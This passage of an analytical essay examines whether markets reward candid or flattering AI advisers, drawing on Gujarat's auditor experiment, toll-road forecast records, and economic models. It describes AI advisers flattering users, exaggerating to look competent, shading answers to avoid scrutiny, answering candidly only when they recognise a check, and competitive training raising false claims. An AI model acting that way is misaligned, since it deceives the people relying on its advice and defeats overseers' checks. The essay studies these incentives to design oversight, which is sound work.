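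Thanassoulis (2022) adds a reason for optimism. In his mathematical model, even a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if those firms respond to new rivals by specialising. Adviser B could specialise in candour, but the minister might not hire it.

AI customers vary a great deal. A private user who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant is paying for advice about their own plan and will lose the money if the restaurant fails. This is close to ordinary financial advice, except that a restaurant can fail within months. The user has good reasons to want accuracy and has a fair chance of learning from a mistake. If the same person asks about a quarrel with a sister, some of the harm from flattering advice falls on the sister, and the user may never connect the advice with the broken relationship.

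A chief executive who asks about a planned takeover pays the adviser with the company's money. If the deal goes wrong, shareholders and employees suffer most of the damage, although the executive may also lose their job, and the results usually take a few years to appear. The executive is therefore in a worse position than the private user to reward honest advice. The board can remedy this by asking its own adviser about the same takeover, much as investors can pay for their own analysis of a company.

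The government department is the hardest case of the three. Taxpayers fund the subscription, but the minister can cancel it, and the minister's own plan is under review. Future pensioners and taxpayers will bear the loss, perhaps twenty years later, and some of them are too young to vote. On each of these points the department resembles the car owner more than the investor. If ministers still keep candid advisers, it will probably be because of the treasury, the opposition, the government's lenders or some other outside party.

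### Taking the choice of auditor away

The strongest evidence that such a market can change comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures their emissions. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, and the report goes to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

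The system required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. They could also lose their licence for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

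Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
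- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Independent measurements showed that 29% of the readings falsely put a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Six months after the last audit, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

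Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not precisely measure each one's contribution, although other evidence suggested that the bonuses for accuracy helped. They think each change depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their own auditors, an auditor known for leniency would have attracted business despite occasional checks. If auditors had earned more without any checks, they could have taken bribes on top of the higher pay. Randomly assigned auditors on the old fee could not have afforded to do the work.

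The reports also mattered because the regulator could act on them by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. It used its harshest penalties on plants far above the limit. Better reports might have achieved much less if the plant's manager had been the only person to read them.

### The same arrangement for AI advisers

A parliament could adapt this system for AI advice on major bills. An independent budget office would keep a list of qualified AI systems and choose one at random for each bill. All departments would contribute to a fund, which would pay the AI company the same fee whether or not its forecast was welcome. The forecast would go to the budget office as well as the minister.

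The AI's advice would be hard to check because a forecast of how long a pension fund will last can't be tested for decades, whereas engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney ten days later. The checkers could still look for agreeable advice by asking the same AI system the minister's question again, without any sign of who was asking or which answer would be popular. If it told the minister that the fund would last thirty-five years and told the anonymous checker twenty, the slant would be clear even though nobody yet knew the right figure.

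This would be much cheaper than sending engineers to a factory, and the office could repeat each question many times. It would need access to the full conversation, including anything the system had stored about the minister. The checks would also have to look like real requests, because a model that recognised them could give candid answers only then. The method would not reveal honest mistakes or optimism that the system showed to everyone. The office could detect those only by comparing several companies' systems and scoring their shorter-term forecasts as the results came in.

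A minister could have good reasons to refuse. Random assignment would stop a minister from dropping an incompetent adviser as well as a frank one. The minister could be assigned the fifth-best system when the best is available, and companies would have less incentive to improve unless the budget office sent more work to the better ones. Draft policies might leak if outsiders could read the minister's questions. Ministers might also object that voters elected them, not the budget office, and that they are entitled to choose whose advice they take. Limiting the arrangement to published forecasts would answer many of these objections, since the minister could still consult any adviser in private.

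There are also less respectable reasons. The minister would lose a convenient report, and the opposition would get one that embarrassed him or her. Gujarat's plants had to accept their auditors because the regulator required it, and industry had still gone to court to try to end the audits altogether. Professional auditors elsewhere have long kept their old incentives. In 2002, after a series of American accounting scandals, three former heads of the US financial regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

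A board can impose a similar requirement on its chief executive, but a government minister belongs to the body that would have to write the rule. Governments do sometimes bind themselves in this way, as Britain's did by setting up an independent budget forecaster. A new government has the most to gain, because it can show that its predecessor's figures were too optimistic before it has many forecasts of its own to defend.

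## Why long-term advice is the hardest case

A minister who can choose an AI adviser is protected from flattery mainly because an adviser that events prove wrong should lose customers. Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted that news outlets would show less bias when readers soon learn the truth. But nobody will soon learn whether a forecast for a pension fund's twentieth year was right, and simple arithmetic shows how much this delay weakens the minister's protection.

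### What a warning costs

Suppose two AI advisers have similar clients, whose plans all face the same serious risk. The honest adviser warns its clients and loses 10% of them each year because they tire of the warnings. The agreeable adviser doesn't mention the risk and loses nobody until the trouble comes, when 90% leave.

If there is a 30% chance that the trouble comes within a year, and no chance of it later, the agreeable adviser loses 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of its clients on average. The honest one loses 10%, so honesty is better for business.

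If the risk is spread over fifteen years, with a 2% chance of trouble in each, the agreeable adviser loses an average of 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of its clients a year and keeps 0.982¹⁵, or about 76%, after fifteen years. The honest adviser keeps 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The chance that a client has trouble at some point in those years is 26%, so clients are in almost as much danger as before.

Let *w* be the share of clients that the honest adviser loses each year, *d* the share that the agreeable one loses when trouble comes, and *p* the yearly chance of trouble. The honest adviser keeps more clients only if *p* exceeds *w*/*d*, which here is 0.1/0.9, or about 11% a year. A total risk of 30% is that high per year only if it is spread over about three years or less.

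| Change to the fifteen-year example | Honest adviser keeps | Agreeable adviser keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 76% |
| Trouble makes all clients leave the agreeable adviser | 21% | 74% |
| The chance of trouble is 12% a year | 21% | 18% |
| Warnings cost 1% of clients a year | 86% | 76% |
| Warnings cost 10% of clients once, then nothing | 90% | 76% |

Angrier clients would hardly help the honest adviser, B, because an adviser can lose at most all of its clients. Whether a warning keeps driving clients away matters much more. If the clients who dislike the warning leave in the first year and the rest stay, B overtakes its rival after about six years. B could try to limit departures to the first year by stating its forecast clearly once and repeating it only when a decision depends on it.

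The pension fund may be harder than any of these cases. Suppose it is certain to run out of money in year twenty and not before. By then the honest adviser has 12% of its clients left. The agreeable adviser keeps all of its clients until the money runs out, then drops to 10%.

The example leaves out the clients who would move to the honest adviser once events proved it right. They would help, but a company that discounts future income at 10% a year values a client gained in fifteen years at less than a quarter of one gained today. The example also assumes that the people who choose the adviser in year twenty know what it said in year one, which a new minister may never find out.

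### Forecasts that anyone can check later

Toll roads provide a real market in long-range forecasts. Before construction starts, consultants predict how many vehicles will use the road, and investors rely on that figure when deciding whether to fund it. Anyone can check the forecast against actual traffic once the road opens some years later.

Traffic forecasts for toll roads have a poor record. A review by the Australian government's transport research bureau, BITRE (2019), describes data on 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels that Robert Bain and colleagues collected for the rating agency Standard & Poor's. First-year traffic averaged 23% below forecast, and the gap had barely narrowed by the fifth year. On five Australian toll roads the first-year shortfall averaged 45%, but five roads are too few to show that Australian forecasters were worse than others.

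Railways did worse still. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecasts with first-year use for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. The railways carried an average of 51% fewer passengers than forecast, or 40% fewer if two German outliers are included. The projects opened between 1969 and 1998, and the forecasts did not improve over that period.

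The study also covered 183 road projects, most of them toll-free, whose forecasts erred differently. Half missed by more than 20%, but they were about as likely to be too low as too high, and traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average. A presentation published by BITRE (2019) draws the same contrast between toll-free roads, where forecasts err evenly in both directions, and toll roads, where they tend to be too high.

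Forecasters of traffic on free roads also wait years to learn whether they were right, so delay alone does not seem to make forecasts optimistic. Delay does harm when somebody wants an optimistic forecast, because it postpones the penalty for supplying one.

Forecasters could still earn a reputation by publishing their past results, but few do. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, describes a planned multibillion-dollar railway under the pseudonym A-Train. A potential investor asked the forecaster, a large international consultancy, how accurate its earlier predictions had been. The firm had listed more than twenty similar forecasts among its credentials, but it replied that the results were confidential or that nobody had collected them.

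Flyvbjerg had data on two of those projects. The firm had overestimated first-year demand by 175% in one and 500% in the other. For the A-Train, the firm estimated a 5% chance of a shortfall of 15% or more, but 80% of comparable railways had fallen short by at least that much. The investor decided not to invest.

That firm was not unusual. Steer Davies Gleave, another forecasting company, says it had never formally reviewed its own forecasts before Standard & Poor's published its findings. Traffic counts are public and arrive within a few years of the forecast, so inaccurate forecasters should be much easier to discipline in this market than in one for twenty-year pension forecasts.

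### Lies, honest optimism and winning bids

Flyvbjerg blames strategic misrepresentation, where planners knowingly inflate a forecast to get a project approved, and honest optimism. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced this optimism to people's habit of thinking about the details of their own plan and ignoring how similar plans turned out. Flyvbjerg argues that errors from bad data and crude models would go in both directions, and that forecasters would have reduced them over time.

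That argument is not decisive, because a model can be wrong in the same direction every time. The consultancy Frontier Economics suggests that existing models may be bad at accounting for tolls. For example, a few drivers who value their time very highly raise the average, so a model that assigns every driver the average value will predict too many drivers on the toll road. Surveys add to the error because people say they would pay more than they actually do.

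Competition for contracts can also select forecasts that are too high, even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid to build a toll road and each commissions a traffic forecast. The forecasts are right on average, with a standard deviation of 25%, and the company with the highest one wins because it can offer the most money. The highest of five such forecasts is about 29% too high on average, so the winner should expect roughly 22% less traffic than forecast. This is close to the average shortfall in Bain's data.

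A minister who asks five honest AI advisers about the pension fund and keeps the most encouraging answer tends to get overly optimistic advice, just as an agreeable adviser would give. Consulting several systems helps if the minister averages their answers or asks why they differ.

There is some evidence that incentives matter too. In Flyvbjerg's data, five privately funded railways attracted 30% of the passengers forecast, compared with 62% for 56 public ones. The private sample is small, and the A-Train's forecaster had worked on two of the five, but Standard & Poor's also found that forecasts for privately funded roads were more inflated. Bain listed 21 ways to inflate a toll-road forecast, such as using the top of the range for population growth or discarding awkward observations as outliers. Many of these choices look defensible individually, so a client would struggle to tell whether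 a forecaster was being dishonest or optimistic.

If high forecasts win contracts, the market will select sincere optimists as easily as liars. But the two call for different remedies. An honest optimist may welcome better data, while someone who inflates forecasts on purpose will stop only if they stand to lose by it.

### Suing the forecaster

An optimistic traffic forecast did become expensive in Australia. The engineering company AECOM predicted that about 100,000 vehicles a day would use Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel eighteen months after it opened. The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) reports that 24,000 a day used it in the first six months after tolls began in April 2010. The company that owned the tunnel collapsed, and investors sued AECOM.

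AECOM settled with the tunnel owner's creditors in 2015 for A$280 million, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*, and reportedly decided to stop forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia. AECOM and the tunnel's former owner also settled with more than 1,000 small investors for A$121 million, without admitting liability. Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented the investors, says in *Settlement of the Rivercity class action* that the final payments went out in November 2016, about a decade after the forecast.

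Another forecaster, Arup, settled a A$2.2 billion claim over Brisbane's Airport Link after its former lead forecaster had criticised the traffic models in court, according to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts*. But ENR, an engineering magazine, believed that Arup was still offering traffic forecasts afterwards.

Lawsuits can deter agreeable advice when the loss of clients cannot, because damages can exceed the value of all an adviser's business. In the fifteen-year example, honesty becomes more profitable only if the agreeable adviser expects to lose five times the value of its entire client base when trouble comes. Damages that large are possible only if someone can show that a specific forecast caused a specific loss, and the tunnel's investors could cite a number in their prospectus.

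The bad forecasts also hurt people who had not made them. By the time of BITRE's review, no Australian project that left private investors with the risk of low traffic had gone ahead since the global financial crisis. Investors who could not tell good forecasters from bad ones had apparently stopped trusting any of them, so an honest forecaster would have lost business too.

### When rival advisers protect the client

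An adviser with its own agenda and no competitors may be worthless even to a perfectly rational client. Suppose it wants a minister to believe that a pension fund is sound, and the minister starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of this. The adviser calls the fund sound whenever it is, and also in three-sevenths of the cases where it isn't. A verdict of "sound" is then right half the time, which is just enough for the minister to accept it. Across many such funds, the minister would be right 70% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the adviser and calling every fund unsound.

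Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a general version of this problem, with many yes-or-no questions and an adviser that always wants the answer to be yes. If the questions are unrelated, the client gains nothing from advice that is best for the adviser. If they are related, the advice can raise the number of correct answers by at most half.

Competition can improve on this a great deal, even if every adviser has an agenda. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove it for clients whose interests are close to a weighted combination of the advisers' interests. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for the client when the true state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be how good it is for adviser *i*. The condition is that there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant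 *c* such that

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The smaller ε is, the better the combination matches the client's interests.

In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's goal includes the patient's recovery, but it also favours its sponsor's drugs. One company's extra sale is another's loss, so these biases cancel out when the systems' goals are averaged, and the average matches what the doctor wants.

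In one version of the model, each company commits to a way of answering, and the client then evaluates the systems and signs up with the best one. Collina and colleagues show that the client does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly loyal adviser. If a loyal adviser would be worth 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the client gets at least 0.70.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the client were getting less than that. Any company could then win the contract by answering as a loyal adviser would. If no company wants to, they must all like the present outcome at least as much as the one loyal advice would produce. But the client's interests are roughly a weighted average of theirs, so the present outcome cannot be much worse for the client than loyal advice.

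Delay makes it harder for the client to evaluate the systems. Collina and colleagues assume that the client can work out how much each system would help, on average, across all the cases that might arise. A programmer can find this out fairly well in a month. A minister's office that tries two pension advisers for a month learns which one writes clearly and which is pleasant to deal with, but not which is right about year twenty. Competition makes companies loyal to a well-informed client, but here they would compete to do well in the trial, which would make them agreeable instead.

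For averaging to remove the advisers' biases, those biases also have to differ. The drug companies favour different drugs, but AI models trained on users' approval may all learn to please the user, and no weighted average of their advice would remove a bias they share. All the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's scan leaned towards the user's view.

Collina and colleagues offer some evidence that a mix of models can match people's preferences more closely than any single model. They had 100 versions of an AI system rate films, then looked for the weights that best reproduced human viewers' average ratings. The best weighted combination had more than 70% less squared error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than that version.

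The researchers needed the viewers' real ratings to find those weights. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, but a minister who wanted to combine several pension forecasts this way would have to know the weights, and the outcomes that could reveal them are twenty years away.

### When nobody can check the answer

Cheng and Reshidi's model also assumes that a user who checks an answer learns the truth, which is less plausible when the outcome is years away. If nobody can check a twenty-year forecast at all, the company does best by having its AI exaggerate.

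The size of the exaggeration depends on how much weight the AI's evidence deserves compared with what the user already believed, on a scale from 0 to 1. This weight is *β*ₕ for an AI as good as the company advertises and *β*ₗ for the AI the user actually gets. Without any checks, the company multiplies the distance between the AI's estimate and the user's expectation by √(*β*ₕ/*β*ₗ). In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the weights are 0.97 and 0.3, so the factor is 1.8. If the AI estimated that the fund would run out ten years sooner than the minister thought, it would report eighteen years sooner.

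If customers take boldness for competence and can never check it, the market might reward alarming pension forecasts. This is a serious objection to the idea that delay always favours soothing advice, and it means that how ministers react to surprising forecasts matters a great deal.

An office can still partly check a long-term forecast, for instance by asking the treasury to review it. The review may expose weak reasoning, even though it doesn't show what will happen in year twenty. Cheng and Reshidi expect even an imperfect check to give the company a reason to avoid scrutiny. If the office mostly reviews surprising forecasts, the company can again benefit from flattery.

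Suppose the adviser's best estimate is *t* years away from the minister's expectation and it reports a figure *y* years away. If the company advertises nearly perfect reliability, it does best to choose the *y* that minimises

(chance of a check) × (*v* + (*y* − *t*)²),

where *v* is the variance of the adviser's own error. A small step towards the minister's view lowers the chance of a check straight away, while the cost of the distortion starts from almost nothing.

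Suppose the office checks 20% of forecasts that match its expectation, and two percentage points more for each year a forecast differs from it. The adviser's best estimate is twenty years away from the minister's. If the adviser's typical error is ten years (*v* = 100), it should report a difference of about eighteen years. If its typical error is twenty years (*v* = 400), it should report the minister's own estimate.

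Cheng and Reshidi prove that if advertised reliability is high enough, advisers shade their answers more on topics where they remain more uncertain relative to how much their estimates vary. This is a second reason to worry about long-term advice, since forecasts usually become less certain the further ahead they reach. But the flattery fades if the adviser is nearly as good as advertised. At a given level of advertised reliability, it also fades if the adviser knows almost nothing, because the adviser then has to exaggerate to look informed.

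### Competing for an audience that never learns the truth

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when AI systems compete and nobody sees the consequences. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Another AI played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions, and in one variant also on the audience's comments.

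In the variant that used the comments, the training made the models' messages more popular, usually by a few percentage points. It also made several kinds of misconduct more common, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
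| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False election claims | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims in Qwen's social media posts almost tripled, but most of the other changes were small, and Llama's posts became more accurate. Misleading claims became more common in Qwen's sales pitches, but the pitches gained almost no popularity, so deception cannot have won over their audience. El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, and participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

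The experiment tested persuasion rather than advice, and the simulated audience had no plans for the models to flatter. It is most relevant to the pension minister because the audience judged only the message, and no customer received a faulty product and returned it. An office that renews its subscription long before the fund can fail judges its adviser in much the same way. The results suggest that this kind of competition can make an AI somewhat less truthful without anyone asking for it, but they do not show a collapse in honesty.

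### Whether honest advice wins in the end

One hopeful reply is that principals with honest advisers will make better decisions and outcompete the rest. The A-Train's investor avoided a project that would probably have disappointed it. On one of the forecaster's earlier railways, a private consortium relied on an inflated forecast and lost a fortune. Investors who repeatedly lose money have less to invest, so over time those who ask hard questions should control more of the money.

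This process is slow when disasters are rare. Suppose companies with agreeable advisers grow by 6% a year because they spend nothing on precautions, while those with honest advisers grow by 5%. Each year a careless company has a 2% chance of a crisis that halves its size. The two groups grow at almost the same rate on average. But after fifteen years, 74% of the careless companies have had no crisis, and each is about 15% larger than a careful one. Anyone looking for successful companies to imitate would mostly find careless ones.

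Competition between principals sometimes rewards optimism. Flyvbjerg points out that when cities compete for national railway funding, a city that corrected its optimistic forecast while the others did not would lose the money to them. A minister who admits that the pension fund will run short may lose the election to an opponent who doesn't. For elections to discourage this optimism, voters would have to punish it before the fund ran short. Nor, in practice, does a rival country take over a government because its pension forecasts were poor.

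Short-term forecasts are a better way to get around the delay. An AI adviser could publish thousands of predictions that come due within a year, far more than a traffic consultant makes in a career. If it regularly estimated 30% risks at 20%, about 85 such predictions would usually be enough to reveal the bias.

However, an adviser could learn to give accurate forecasts for next year but soothing ones for twenty years out, since only the short-term forecasts affect its score. Companies also replace their models so often that by the time a model has a long track record, nobody uses it. A company could test a new model by giving it old data and asking it to predict what happened next, but the outcome may already be in the model's training data.

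The results of plans made decades ago are already known. Flyvbjerg recommends comparing each new forecast with the outcomes of similar projects, which Kahneman called taking the outside view. For the A-Train, a comparison with 61 earlier railways cut the expected number of first-year passengers from 14.1 million to 8.3 million. Britain, Denmark and Switzerland require such methods for some transport projects.

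A finance ministry could do the same with pensions by measuring how far old official forecasts missed. This would show whether adviser A's confidence is reasonable, though not whether adviser B is right about this fund. Forecasters often object that their project is unique, as the A-Train's forecasters did, and the objection would be valid for a pension reform that really has no precedent.

AI could also make checking easy enough that offices check everything. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, this would replace flattery with exaggeration, but the exaggeration shrinks quickly as checks become more common. In their illustration, an adviser that privately expects a ten-year difference reports eighteen years if nobody checks, about twelve if users check a quarter of all answers, and 10.6 if they check every one. Getting rid of the flattery would be worth an error of seven months in ten years.

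A cheap check of a twenty-year forecast can test its reasoning but not whether it will come true. An office could have a second AI look for each of Bain's 21 tricks, or ask what happens to the pension fund if people live three years longer than assumed. The office would have to run the same checks on adviser A's reassuring page as on B's warning. The A-Train's investor had reason to pay for such an investigation because its own money was at stake, but a minister who hopes to announce the pension plan next week has a reason to skip it.
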